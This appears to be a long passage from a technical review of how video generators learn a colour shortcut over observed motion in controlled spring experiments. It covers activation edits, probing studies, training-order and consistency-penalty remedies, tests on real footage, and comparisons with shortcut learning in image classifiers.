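The full edit has another problem. Attention in this model runs in both directions, so observed-frame tokens can attend to future-frame tokens, and the borrowed activations may already contain traces of the fast swing that the aligned run was generating.

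The controller answers part of this objection, because it builds an edit for a new swing without any activations from the matching aligned run. But its four directions and its coefficients still come from differences between aligned and conflict runs. It also receives the answer to the main question, since the experimenter tells it whether to request fast or slow motion. (The true frequency in the formula for θ is a smaller concern. Replacing it with the middle of the requested band would change the phase by less than five degrees.)

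The recovery measure R also does not show that the controller restores the particular rate in the frames. If every edit changed a swing at 2.6 into one at exactly 5.8, R would fall from 1.23 at an aligned frequency of 5.2 to 0.84 at 6.4, and every edit in that range would count as near-full recovery. Adding the exact frequency and the size of the swing to the formula barely improved its predictions of the coordinates, which also suggests that the edit mainly switches between bands.

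Free fall is a more demanding test, because always producing the middle of a gravity range would come within 0.002 of the target in only about one case in five. The controller did so in 61 of 64. It received the target gravity as an input, but the result still shows that a physical quantity can control the output in fine steps. Free fall also provides direct evidence that observed motion persists despite a conflicting colour, because the unedited videos stay in the correct gravity range.

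A formula that maps physical variables to activations can succeed even if the model does not represent those variables. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) demonstrated this in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* with a transformer that predicts the next view of two moving discs. They could read the discs' positions and velocities from its activations, but pushing the activations along the readout directions did not move a disc in the predicted view. When they instead fitted a map from the true state to the activations and overwrote one layer with its output, the disc did move.

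Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the map was writing an approximation of the model's partly drawn next view, and that the model may never have learned the underlying simulator. The spring controller is a similar map, but it shifts four coordinates instead of overwriting a whole layer. Its success shows that the physical variables are a convenient way to control the model, but doesn't prove that the model uses them itself.

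A useful control would use the edit to request fast motion for a slow red mass, a case the model already continues correctly. If the mass sped up, the edit would be overriding the motion in the frames rather than releasing the model's information about it. The published tests instead edit failed runs towards the motion in their frames.

The evidence that the models can use the observed motion is stronger in the colour sweep than in any of the edits. Changing the failed inputs to purple usually restored the observed motion, and in Model A it did so for both fast and slow swings. A rule based only on colour could not restore both, because it would give every purple mass the same speed.

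The evidence is weaker for fast swings in Model C, where purple rarely helped. The researchers amplified a single head in this same model and direction. Amplification may have restored motion that was present but weak, or created fast motion that the conflict run did not contain.

### When an edit creates its own pathway

Another risk of editing a few directions is that the edit can produce the expected output through a pathway the model does not normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed.

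Suppose that two inputs differ along direction a, but nothing later in the network responds to a. Changes along another direction, b, can affect the output, but both inputs have the same value along b. Copying the value along either direction from one input to the other does not change the output. But copying the value along the combined direction (a + b)/√2 changes b by half the difference in a. If the inputs differ by 4 along a, the edit moves b by 2. The output changes as though the edit had transferred a feature that the model was using.

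Makelov and colleagues found this effect in language models, in the small networks that process each token between attention steps. They show it can also occur when editing several directions at once, but argue it is less likely in the residual stream, the running total that each block adds to.

This makes the objection less serious for most of the spring edits, which act on the residual stream. The full edit also replaces the whole state of the observed-frame tokens, so it has no partial direction to mix. The researchers chose the four directions because they account for the differences between real runs, not because they change the output, so an inactive direction like b is unlikely to be among them.

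The amplified head is more exposed to this problem because a gain of 8 pushes its values well beyond the original change. Wang and colleagues checked whether any large disturbance would produce recovery. Across the 48 failures, recovery rose with the size of the change along the aligned-minus-conflict direction. Once they accounted for that, the overall size of the change had almost no association with recovery. A random disturbance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not rule out a normally inactive pathway in the same direction.

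### Reading physics from activations

Researchers can look for the observed motion more directly with a probe, a simple predictor trained to estimate a quantity from a network's activations. Esmati and colleagues used probes to test whether video generators distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones, such as clips in which an object vanishes. They ran the generation process backwards from each clip to recover the activations that would occur in generating it. Probes on the activations of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan classified 81.27% of clips correctly on average, whereas probes on the VAE's latents performed at chance.

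A probe for plausibility would miss the colour shortcut. But Esmati and colleagues also probed three video generators for the starting velocity of balls, using the simulator that Kang and colleagues used. The readings explained 88% of the variation in velocity for Wan and at least 99% for the other two generators.

Information that can be read at some depth may not control the output there. Plausibility was easiest to read after Wan's block 22, but adding noise had the largest effect in blocks 3 to 5. The spring-trained version of Wan had stopped responding to edits of the observed-frame tokens by block 13. The studies measure different things, but both suggest that information can be easiest to read after the blocks where changing it has the most effect. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

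*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied video encoders, which turn clips into internal representations but do not generate video. The researchers could read speed from the encoders' early layers, but direction became readable only about a third of the way through. The encoders represented plausibility and direction in nearly separate sets of dimensions, which is another reason not to treat evidence about plausibility as evidence about motion.

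Joseph and colleagues needed dozens of dimensions to control the direction of motion accurately, and editing along a single probe direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees. This seems to conflict with the four-coordinate result, but their task was harder because direction could take any value around a full circle, whereas the spring edit chooses between two speed bands and adjusts for phase. They also judged success by what a probe read after the edit, not by a generated video, and they caution that diffusion models may be organised differently.

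*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) combined probes with generated video. It examined three large pretrained generators, including the 14-billion-parameter Wan, using simulated clips of rolling, colliding and flying objects. Simple probes could read speed, direction and gravity, and the information was concentrated in the tokens covering the object. After the researchers recalibrated the scale on ten clips, most readings for Wan and CogVideoX remained accurate in altered scenes, such as when a soda can replaced the ball.

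Kneifl and colleagues also pushed the activations along a probe's direction for "right" in videos where a ball would otherwise roll left. This reversed some of the balls in all three generators, while pushing towards "left" reversed none. They intervened only in the early, noisy part of generation, whereas the single-head edit in the spring model worked only when it included the late steps. They could not steer other quantities this way, so they have not shown that the speed their probes decode determines the speed of the generated motion.

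None of these probing studies tested inputs in which a learned colour cue conflicts with the observed speed. Wang and colleagues had such inputs but do not report probing the unedited runs on them. The probe would need to be trained on masses whose colour does not predict their speed, since otherwise it could infer speed from colour. If it then decoded "fast" from an unedited run in which the model was generating a slow red mass, the correct motion would be present in the model without an edit having inserted it.

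## What prevents or reduces the shortcut?

Editing a model's activations can restore the right speed, but someone has to specify that speed first, so it is a poor practical remedy. Changing the order of training has worked much better. Wang and colleagues first taught a pretrained generator how grey masses swing, then trained it on the biased red and blue clips. This prevented most of the shortcut from developing.

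### Learning the motion first

Wang and colleagues trained two versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan. The direct version, described earlier, trained only on the biased clips. The neutral-first version began with 10,000 updates on 2,048 clips of dark grey masses, with slow and fast swings equally common. It then trained on the same biased clips as the direct version, in the same order. The researchers tested both on 128 swings that neither had trained on.

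| Biased updates | Version | Aligned: observed motion | Conflict: observed motion | Conflict: colour's speed | Conflict: compromise | Conflict: off-family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Direct | 83.6% | 11.7% | 61.7% | 16.4% | 10.2% |
| 2,000 | Neutral-first | 93.8% | 78.1% | 12.5% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| 5,000 | Direct | 93.0% | 7.0% | 65.6% | 23.4% | 3.9% |
| 5,000 | Neutral-first | 96.1% | 78.1% | 7.0% | 14.8% | 0.0% |
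| 10,000 | Direct | 96.1% | 9.4% | 58.6% | 28.1% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | Neutral-first | 93.8% | 80.5% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

After 10,000 biased updates, the neutral-first version followed the observed motion on conflict inputs more often than the direct version did, by 71.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 63.3 to 78.9). It followed the motion on 91 swings where the direct version did not, and the reverse never happened. On aligned inputs, it was behind the direct version by only three videos out of 128.

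At the end of the grey stage, changing a mass from red to blue shifted the median frequency by only 0.056 radians per second, although the centres of the two bands are 3.2 radians per second apart. Colour gained some influence during the biased stage. After 2,000 biased updates, the model followed the observed motion 17.2 points more often when the swings were grey than when the same swings were in the conflicting colour. By 10,000 updates this gap had narrowed to 11.7 points, so the protection did not weaken over that period. Wang and colleagues did not measure the gap beyond 10,000 updates, although they trained their smaller spring models for much longer.

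The linear model used earlier to explain colour's advantage suggests why the order matters. Training changes the weights only while the predictions are wrong. If motion already supplies a share k of the correct answer when the biased stage begins, colour and motion divide only the remaining 1 − k between them, and colour ends up contributing

(1 − k) · a² / (a² + b²),

where a and b are the strengths of the colour and motion signals. With a = 1 and b = 0.6, colour contributes 74% if k is zero but 37% if k is one half, in which case motion wins on conflict inputs. The first stage therefore doesn't have to be perfect. The grey-trained Wan was still an unreliable spring generator, especially for fast swings.

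The neutral-first version had more training on springs, but this probably doesn't explain its advantage. It was already at 78.1% after 12,000 total updates, whereas the direct version was at 9.4% after 10,000 and had not improved since 2,000. A cleaner control would give the direct version the same total number of updates. Another would mix the grey clips with the coloured ones, to separate the effect of showing the grey clips first from the effect of including them at all. The confidence interval covers variation between swings but not between training runs, and the smaller models varied a good deal from run to run.

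Training order also changed the commitment depth, beyond which edits stop working. On the same 17 slow swings, it lay between blocks 14 and 15 in the neutral-first version, two blocks later than in the direct version. The depth also varied within the neutral-first run. Among failures at 2,000 biased updates, those already present at 1,000 were typically editable up to block 12, and new ones up to block 15. On some swings, edits at blocks 13 and 14 stopped working, then worked again later in training.

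Using this method on real footage would require clips without the misleading cue. Converting video to black and white removes hue but leaves brightness, texture and setting, so a highway is still recognisable. Even the spring's red and blue would become slightly different greys after a standard conversion, at about 104 and 98 on a scale from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues avoided this by drawing every mass in the same grey.

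### Penalising a response to colour

Another approach keeps the biased data but changes the loss. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* does this for models that predict sound from video, with a method it calls counterfactual consistency. At each training step, the program makes a copy of the clip in a random colour, runs the model on both versions, and penalises any difference between the two predicted sounds:

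L = ‖f(x, s) − y‖² + λ · E ‖f(x, s) − f(x′, s)‖².

Here x is the video, s is the scene information, y is the true sound, x′ is the recoloured video and λ is the weight of the penalty. On perfectly confounded data, only the second term distinguishes the causal rule from the shortcut. It is zero for the causal rule and large for the shortcut, because the shortcut's answer changes with the colour.

The study proves that the causal rule has the lowest training error of all predictors that ignore appearance, though it notes that this is close to true by definition. The proof also requires an intervention that changes only appearance, which can be hard to guarantee outside a simulator. For instance, recolouring a car's red brake lights would remove real information about its next speed.

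The clearest result on real images comes from handwritten digits, each tinted with its own colour in training. When the colours no longer matched the digits, a model trained without the penalty produced the right digit's tone in 16.0% of tests, where chance was 10%. A model trained with the penalty did so in 93.0%, while accuracy on matched colours fell only from 100% to 98%. In the moving-blob experiment, the penalty raised accuracy on decoupled colours from 52% to 100%. It also worked in the flow-matching sound generator, where it made the predicted denoising direction the same for both appearances.

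Ordinary data augmentation, which trains the model to produce the true sound from the recoloured clip too, can work as well as the penalty. In the simulation with lists of numbers, the decoupled error was 0.1827 with plain training, 0.0012 with augmentation and 0.0011 with the penalty. The study did not run this comparison on the digits. The penalty did better when few clips came with a recorded sound, because it compares the model's two outputs and never uses the true sound for the recoloured copy. With sound for only 2% of the clips, its error was 0.0036, against 0.0055 for augmentation. A video generator would gain little from this advantage, since every training clip already includes the later frames that the model must learn to produce.

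The penalty works better in later layers of the network. When the study applied it to the first or second hidden layer, the decoupled error was still 0.08 to 0.10, compared with 0.0018 at the third layer and 0.0010 at the output. Evidently, an early layer made less sensitive to colour still passes on enough colour information for later layers to use.

### Why a shared code did not help

Some models that generate sound and video together pass both through one shared internal code, in the hope that it will represent the event behind them. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* tested small versions of this idea and found that they gave almost no protection against the shortcut. The decoupled error was 0.182 for the plain model, 0.164 for a model that had to compress the video into six numbers, and 0.152 for one that used a single code both to predict the sound and to reconstruct the video. Splitting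 the code into a shared part and a part private to the video also failed.

If every event has its own colour, a code for the colour is as short as a code for the event and predicts the sound equally well in training. Compression therefore favours neither code, while reconstructing the video favours keeping the colour.

The study also compared its penalty with three methods that look for rules that hold across several training sets, among them invariant risk minimisation. Each method received two sets with different pairings of colour and event. All three had errors of about 0.08, compared with 0.001 for the penalty. But their errors were just as high on data like their training data, so they had failed to learn the task well. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether such methods stop a shortcut.

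### Several cues at once

Recolouring removes a cue only if someone thought to recolour it. In one experiment, three separate appearance features were correlated with the event, and the penalty covered none, one, two or all three. The table gives the errors after decoupling.

| How well each feature predicts the event | None covered | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0.1597 | 0.1710 | 0.2005 | 0.0001 |
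| With probability 0.8 | 0.0040 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

When each feature predicted the event perfectly, leaving even one uncorrected left the whole shortcut in place. When the features were imperfect predictors, each correction reduced it. The imperfect case is probably the better guide to real footage, because a street's width, parked cars and lighting each predict traffic speed only roughly. There is still no general way to find cues that nobody has thought of.

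### What changes when the output is a video

Recolouring a mass doesn't change the correct sound, but it does change the correct video, because a red mass should stay red. No one seems to have tested the consistency penalty on a video generator, so what follows is reasoning rather than a reported result.

Applying the loss unchanged to the spring clips would teach the model to change a mass's colour to match its speed. The training data show how a slow red mass should continue, but they contain no slow blue mass, so only the penalty applies to that input. The penalty is zero if both inputs produce the same video, and the model is already trained to produce a slow red mass for the red input. The blue mass would therefore turn red and swing slowly. Similarly, a fast red mass would turn blue. The model would have no training error and no penalty, and it would score 100% on the physics-follow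 rate while getting the colour wrong on every conflict input. The existing spring models already do something similar with purple masses, which can take on the colour that goes with their speed.

One solution is to recolour the target as well. If T is an operation that recolours every frame of a clip, the penalty becomes

‖f(T(x)) − T(f(x))‖²,

so that recolouring the input should recolour the output and do nothing else. Since the generator works on latents, and recolouring the pixels has no simple equivalent there, one would have to decode the output before comparing. The noisy future frames that the network receives during training would have to change colour too, or they would contradict the conditioning frames.

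Augmentation is simpler than adding a penalty to the loss. Recolouring a whole clip of a fast blue mass produces a clip of a fast red mass, the combination missing from the training data, and the model can then be trained with the usual loss. If every clip is coloured red or blue at random, colour no longer predicts speed.

The alternative is to compare only the motion of the two outputs, using a position track or optical flow. A simple tracker might be enough for a mass on a plain background. Real footage would probably need a learned measure of motion, which could itself be biased towards appearance. *SemanticMoments* (2026) argues that even video encoders designed to separate motion from appearance still rely on appearance, because their training objectives reward encoding it.

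### Changing the training clips

Recolouring is an easy way to add conflict examples, but they can also be collected or simulated. A few mismatched examples were enough to correct the sound models described earlier if they were trained for long enough, and more varied combinations of objects greatly reduced implausible clips in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Neither result shows how many examples of fast red masses a video generator needs.

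Balancing the training data had mixed results on real footage. In *SIFT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a link between two kinds of motion rather than between appearance and motion. The camera and the objects move together in most videos, and generators often move one when the prompt asks only for the other. The researchers fine-tuned Wan on 4,000 clips divided evenly between camera movement alone, object movement alone, both and neither. Human ratings of physical plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.79 to 3.53 for prompts where only the camera should move, but fell from 2.75 to 2.43 for prompts where only the object should move. Balanced data may therefore be less effective in a large pretrained generator than the small experiments suggest, although 4,000 clips is very little compared with its pretraining data.

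*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) uses gradients, weighted towards the moving parts of the picture, to estimate which training clips improve a given kind of generated motion, and then selects 10% of the data for fine-tuning. One could use these scores to look for the clips behind a colour shortcut, but the method is meant to improve motion in general, and its selection experiments do not test for such a shortcut.

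### Methods that aim at physical motion

Much recent work on physics in video generators adds a teacher, a reward or an architectural change. Many of these methods start from text prompts, which contain no observed motion that an appearance cue could override.

*SIFT*'s remedy is to train the generator on its own videos. The model starts from pure noise and a written prompt and takes three denoising steps. A classifier then judges whether the camera, the object, both or neither is moving, and the loss is computed from that judgement. Training alternates between two classifiers so that the generator does not learn to exploit the quirks of one. Human ratings for object-only prompts rose to 3.84. The colour problem seems to require a loss on motion instead of pixels, which this method provides, but the classifiers do not measure speed. The tests also examine how well the model separates camera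 movement from object movement, not whether it relies on an appearance shortcut.

*VideoREPA* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses a video encoder as a teacher. For each training clip, it computes the similarity between every pair of the encoder's tokens, within and across frames, and trains the generator to reproduce those similarities. This raised CogVideoX's physical-commonsense score on VideoPhy, a text-to-video benchmark, by 24.1%, to 40.1. VideoPhy does not test for an appearance shortcut. In *SIFT*'s comparison, the same method made camera-only videos considerably more plausible but object-only videos only slightly more so.

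With perfectly biased data, a teacher that uses only the training clips will score the shortcut as highly as the correct rule. The teacher could still help by making motion easier for the generator to extract, since doing this reduced the shortcut in the sound experiments.

The same applies to two related methods. *MoAlign* (2025) first extracts the motion-specific part of an encoder's features and aligns the generator with that part alone, which makes the generator less likely to pick up colour from the encoder. *Enhancing Video Physical Consistency via Role-aware Joint Training and Modality-decoupled Denoising* (2026) trains the generator with optical flow as an extra signal. It warns that the model may use the flow itself as a shortcut, so it gradually reduces that supervision during training.

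*SHIFT* (2026) instead fine-tunes image-to-video models with a reward for motion, arguing that the standard denoising loss gives no explicit incentive to preserve how much things move. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) changes how attention encodes token positions and evaluates the result on VideoPhy. None of these four methods seems to have a published test in which colour contradicts observed motion.

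Inference-time rewards guide generation without changing the generator's weights. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts the internal representation of later frames from earlier ones. The method slides a window along a generated video and rewards the video when the later frames match V-JEPA 2's prediction. It can use the reward to steer denoising, choose the best of 16 candidates, or do both. On Physics-IQ, with several seconds of real video as input, using both raised the score of MAGI-1, a 24-billion-parameter generator, from about 55% to 62%.

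This setting includes observed motion, so it is closer to the spring test than a text prompt is, but Physics-IQ does not test for an appearance shortcut. Whether the reward would detect the colour shortcut depends on which frames the window covers. If the window covers the end of the conditioning frames and the start of the generated ones, the reward could detect the change of speed. Later windows would contain only a mass swinging slowly and regularly, which is easy to predict.

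Choosing among candidates also requires at least one good candidate. The direct version of Wan follows the observed motion 9.4% of the time on conflict inputs. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 16 attempts would include a correct one 79% of the time. But some swings probably fail with almost any starting noise, and for those a larger search would mostly produce more videos of red masses moving slowly.

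## Do large pretrained video generators do this on real footage?

No study seems to have shown that large pretrained video generators follow colour instead of motion on real footage. In the experiments where colour overrode observed motion, the researchers had built the correlation between colour and motion into the training clips. This includes the experiment on the pretrained model Wan, which learned the shortcut from red and blue springs rather than from its original training footage. Several recent studies have measured motion in large generators as released. They found that many factors unrelated to physics affected speed, but no study changed only an object's colour.

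### What would count as proof

A convincing test starts from a correlation measured in the training data. Without one, researchers can't predict which colour should make an object speed up, and almost any change in motion could look like a shortcut afterwards.

The strength of the correlation also matters. The sound experiments showed that a small share of exceptions can prevent most of the shortcut, given enough training. Few visible properties can predict speed perfectly across all real footage, but some might do so within a narrow subset, for instance if one brand of toy car appeared only in slow-motion advertisements. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* leaves open whether real video collections contain such subsets.

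The test inputs must differ only in appearance, with the same motion, prompt, clip length and starting noise. Something other than appearance must also determine the correct motion. Many large generators start from a single image, which contains no motion, so it is sensible for them to guess a car's speed from the scenery. A single image is enough for the test only when physics determines what happens next, as with a ball that falls from rest.

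Finally, the change of colour has to alter the motion more than an irrelevant edit of the same size does, and in the direction that the correlation predicts. Generators can react to any disturbance of their input. In *Motion Without State*, a study of balls on tracks, Li and colleagues added a bump or dip 15 mm high to the track and looked at the ball's path before it got there, where nothing should change. The path shifted by 4 to 11 mm in three of the six open-weight generators they tested (models that anyone can download). As a control, they drew the same shape on the lower edge of the track, which the ball never touches. The bumps and dips on the rolling surface shifted the path 1.8 to 3.5 times as much as this irrelevant edit, so the generators were reacting to the track ahead, not just to a change in the picture.

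### The highway example

Traffic would be a natural place to look for a correlation between scenery and speed. Wang and colleagues contrast highways with residential streets, but only as an illustration, without measurements. Researchers could use footage with recorded car speeds to check how well the scenery alone predicts them.

The link between highways and fast cars is unlikely to be perfect. Cars on highways slow down in traffic jams, so the ordinary road footage used to train a generator probably includes many exceptions of the kind that the spring clips left out.

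Scenery also differs from the colour of a mass on a spring because it carries real information about the future. A car speeding down a residential street may soon have to brake for a junction or a speed bump. If a generator slows the car down, that may be a reasonable forecast, even though the conditioning frames show a high speed. To call this an error, one would have to show that generated cars slow down more than real cars filmed at the same speed on similar streets. Paint colour would be a cleaner cue to test, since repainting a car does not change the road ahead.

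Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that video generators made balls fall far too slowly, and one of their four proposed explanations is that the training data contain slow-motion footage. If slow motion is more common for some subjects than for others, a generator could learn to associate those subjects with slow movement. This too is a conjecture, and they did not measure how much slow-motion footage the training sets contain.

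### Recolouring real videos for a sound generator

The closest attempt to test a released model for a colour shortcut concerns sound rather than motion. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* tested MMAudio, a pretrained model that generates soundtracks for silent videos, on 24 real videos, mostly of human actions with characteristic sounds. The researchers edited each video, generated new sound with the same random seed, and compared it with the sound for the original. They repeated this with three seeds per video.

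They measured the change with CLAP, a model that places sounds and written descriptions in a common space. It assigned each soundtrack to a category, such as a type of action, and gave a distance between the two soundtracks.

| Edit to the video | Sound category changed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% brighter | 22% | 0.060 |
| Played backwards | 44% | 0.276 |
| Colour channels rotated | 54% | 0.357 |
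| Converted to grey | 62% | 0.342 |
| Noise matched to the colour rotation | 65% | 0.472 |
| Noise matched to the grey conversion | 60% | 0.400 |
| Replaced by a different video | not reported | 0.673 |

Rotating a video's colours or turning it grey should not change what the event sounds like, yet these edits changed the category of MMAudio's sound in more than half of the tests. Random pixel noise did the same, so the result is not strong evidence that MMAudio relies on colour. For each video, the noise had the same mean squared effect on the pixels as the colour edit it was compared with. The typical change was about 10% of the full brightness range for the grey conversion and 17% for the colour rotation. Noise matched to the rotation changed the category at least as often as the rotation did, and the results for grey were nearly the same as for its matched noise.

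The study therefore concludes that MMAudio is sensitive to disturbances in general, without claiming to have found a colour shortcut. That reading is right, but the test doesn't rule out a colour shortcut either. Fine-grained noise is rare in ordinary video and may disrupt a network more than a smooth colour change with the same squared error, so the test could miss a modest effect of colour.

A more basic limitation is that the test counts any change of category. In the controlled experiments, the wrong sound was the one that training had paired with the colour. Nobody knows which colours go with which sounds in MMAudio's training data, so the researchers could not predict which category a recoloured video should move to. That prediction would need a measured correlation between colour and sound.

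They also tried to make MMAudio less sensitive to colour. They fine-tuned it for 1,500 steps on 18 other videos, training it to respond to a recoloured clip as the original model had responded to the unedited one. They repeated this three times and tested the results on 12 videos with two seeds each:

| Edit to the video | Category changed, original model | Category changed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
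| Converted to grey | 70.8% | 54.2% |
| Colour channels rotated | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| Random noise | 83.3% | 70.8% |
| Played backwards | 58.3% | 43.1% |

The fine-tuned models still produced clearly different sounds for different videos, so the training had not made them ignore their input. But it did not change their response to colour rotation, and it reduced their responses to noise and reversed motion almost as much as their response to grey. Reversing a video can change what it should sound like, so lower sensitivity to reversal is not obviously an improvement. The fine-tuning seems to have dampened MMAudio's responses to edits in general, whereas the same kind of penalty achieved a near-complete repair in the controlled experiments.

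### What else changes the speed

Factors other than colour also affect the motion in a generated video, so a test of colour has to hold them constant. Li and colleagues measured several of these factors in nine image-to-video models and more than 5,000 videos, keeping the physical law and the ball's starting state the same.

One is the wording of the prompt. In some scenes, a ball leaves a ramp, bounces off one or more angled plates and should land in a tray. Seven models kept the scene intact. When the prompt for the three-plate scenes said that the ball comes to rest in the tray, it did so in 98% to 100% of the usable videos from six of them. To check whether the bounces would have carried the ball there, Li and colleagues took videos in which it had gone the wrong way and used a simulator to continue the motion from its last correct bounce. In those six models, the generated balls reached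 the tray 14 to 76 percentage points more often than the simulated ones.

They then replaced the prompt with a neutral one that said only that the ball leaves the track and moves under gravity. Arrivals fell by 33 to 96 points across the seven models. Part of this drop occurred because the neutral prompt also made the motion 1.2 to 2.4 times slower, so many clips ended before the ball had settled. Among clips in which the ball did settle, only Cosmos 3 Nano and Wan 2.2 still showed a clear drop.

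The slowdown matters more for a test of colour, because it shows that a few words can more than double the time an object takes to move. Li and colleagues' prompts also name the ball's colour. A researcher who repainted the ball would therefore have to change the colour in the prompt too, or leave it out, to be sure that the picture and not the text caused a change in speed.

The requested length of the clip has an even larger effect. Li and colleagues generated the same scenes as clips of 3, 5 and 8 seconds with four of the open-weight models. In three of them, the time the ball took to travel increased almost in proportion to the clip's length, as if the model were fitting the same event to each clip. In the fourth, Wan 2.2, the ball moved at the same speed in the 5- and 8-second clips but twice as fast in the 3-second clips.

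Apparent gravity depends on the square of the time a movement takes. If a movement takes 8/3 times as long, the gravity worked out from it falls by a factor of

(8/3)² ≈ 7.1.

Li and colleagues found that apparent gravity was 5.6 to 7.3 times higher in the 3-second clips than in the 8-second ones. The two speeds in the spring experiment differ by a factor of about 2.2, which corresponds to a fivefold difference in spring stiffness. Comparing clips of different lengths without correcting for length could therefore produce a difference as large as the whole colour effect.

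The random seed, which sets the starting noise, also influences the motion. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) prompted three open generators for particular physical values, such as a given strength of gravity or bounciness, and measured the values in the resulting videos. In two of the three, the videos with usable motion settled on one of a few wrong values, and the seed determined which. With CogVideoX, each seed gave nearly the same average gravity for every requested value between 5 and 15 m/s². The same measuring program recovered the requested values almost perfectly from simulated videos, so measurement error does not explain these results.

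They describe this behaviour as

θ̂ = c(z) + ε,

where θ̂ is the measured value, z is the seed, c(z) is the value that the seed produces and ε is random variation. The requested value does not appear. If a red and a blue version of a scene use different seeds, the difference between them includes c(z₁) − c(z₂), which has nothing to do with colour. Using the same seed for both, as in the spring experiment, removes this term if the seed acts the same way on both pictures. Some commercial generators don't let users set the seed, so a test on those would need many videos of each colour to average out the differences.

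If the seed determines the speed even for an object in its usual colour, the model is not following the physics, so changing the colour can't test whether colour overrides physics. The spring study avoided this problem by checking that the model continued the aligned input correctly.

### Studies that come close to an appearance swap

A few studies of large generators did vary the appearance of scenes, though for other purposes. Li and colleagues built eight of their scenes on a table, photographed them, and compared the videos generated from the photographs with those generated from computer renderings of the same geometry. Lighting, texture and background therefore all changed at once. In six of the nine models, every measure stayed within the ordinary variation between seeds. The other three showed problems such as a drifting camera or less accurate bounces, but Li and colleagues did not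 attribute a change in the ball's overall pace to the photographs in any model.

This is mild evidence that large generators do not change an object's speed whenever its appearance changes. We can conclude little from it about learned cues, because there is no particular reason to expect photographs to be associated with faster or slower balls in the training data. With only eight scenes and three seeds for each, the test could also have missed a small effect.

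A different approach is to compare two objects in the same video. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, filmed hundreds of real scenes in which two objects must move in a fixed relation to each other, then gave the first frame and a prompt to six generators. In one type of scene, two blocks of different mass slide down opposite sides of a ramp with the same slope and surface. Mass makes no difference to the acceleration, so the blocks should arrive together. If they take times t₁ and t₂, the score is

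S = 1 − |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂).

The score equals 1 when the blocks arrive together and about 0.85 when one takes 35% longer than the other. Google's Omni averaged 0.85 and the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 averaged 0.71. The other four models scored between 0.08 and 0.39.

The low scores don't show that the generators relied on appearance, even though only the look of the blocks and the prompt indicate which block is heavier. The score ignores which block arrived first, so it would be just as low if the heavier-looking block arrived first half the time as if it always did. Only a consistent order of arrival would point to a learned cue. The generators also got the timing wrong with two identical balls falling from different heights, where their average scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.54.

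For *Principia*, Thozhiyoor and colleagues also used an image editor to change the background, lighting or surface texture in some first frames, which increased the number of scenes from 401 to 529. They did this to add variety, not to test the effect of appearance. Comparing the motion in each edited scene with the motion in its original would come close to testing whether scenery affects motion, provided the editor did not change the objects or their positions.

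The earlier study of falling balls is the most promising starting point for a test of colour, because the balls start at rest and gravity alone should determine how they fall. Thozhiyoor and colleagues rendered basketballs, footballs, tennis balls, volleyballs and baseballs in front of indoor and outdoor scenes, and had six generators continue from the first frame. The lowest of the six average values for gravity was 1.51 m/s². The figure of 0.38 mentioned earlier matches a variant that steers the ball along a given path. Each of the six averages combines all five kinds of ball, so they do not show whether some kinds fell faster than others. Even separate averages would not isolate colour, because the balls also differ in size and texture.

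The results also vary so much that a small effect of colour would be hard to see. For the five-billion-parameter version of Wan, the middle half of the drops had accelerations from 0.77 to 2.41 m/s². Stating the height of the drop, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity in the prompt did not help. It raised Wan's average slightly, from 1.81 to 2.06 m/s², but lowered Google's Veo 3's from 2.27 to 1.63 m/s².

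The two-ball test uses identical balls, but in Veo 3's videos, at 24 frames per second, the higher ball took anywhere from 42 frames less to 28 frames more than the lower ball to fall the same distance. A timing difference between a red ball and a blue one would therefore be weak evidence of a colour effect unless the same generator produced smaller differences between two red balls.

No published study appears to have made that comparison in an off-the-shelf generator. A small change to the two-ball test would be enough, with a red ball and a blue ball of the same size falling side by side from the same height. Because both balls are in one video, the prompt, clip length and frame rate would be the same for each. Repeating each video with the colours swapped would separate the effect of colour from any tendency to favour one side, and pairs of the same colour would show how much two falls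 normally differ.

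## How does this compare with shortcut learning in image classifiers?

Researchers tested image classifiers with mismatched cues years before anyone tested video generators this way. An image classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "cat", to a picture. In the usual experiment, the model trains on pictures in which an irrelevant feature is correlated with the label, then labels test pictures in which that correlation no longer holds. The spring experiment has the same design, except that the model produces a video instead of a label.

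### Three classic tests

Colored MNIST, introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), consists of handwritten digits tinted red or green. Digits 0 to 4 have the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 have the label 1, except that the experimenters flip a random quarter of the labels. The tint matches the resulting label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in a second, and only 10% in the test set.

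An ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. A rule based on colour alone would score about 85% and 10%, so the network evidently relied mostly on colour. (It probably beat 85% in training by memorising some of the flipped labels.)

The paper's method looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same in both training sets. It scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test set, not far below the 73.0% of a network that was trained only on grey digits. The method can reject colour because colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. In the spring clips colour is always right, so dividing them into two sets would give the method no such difference to detect.

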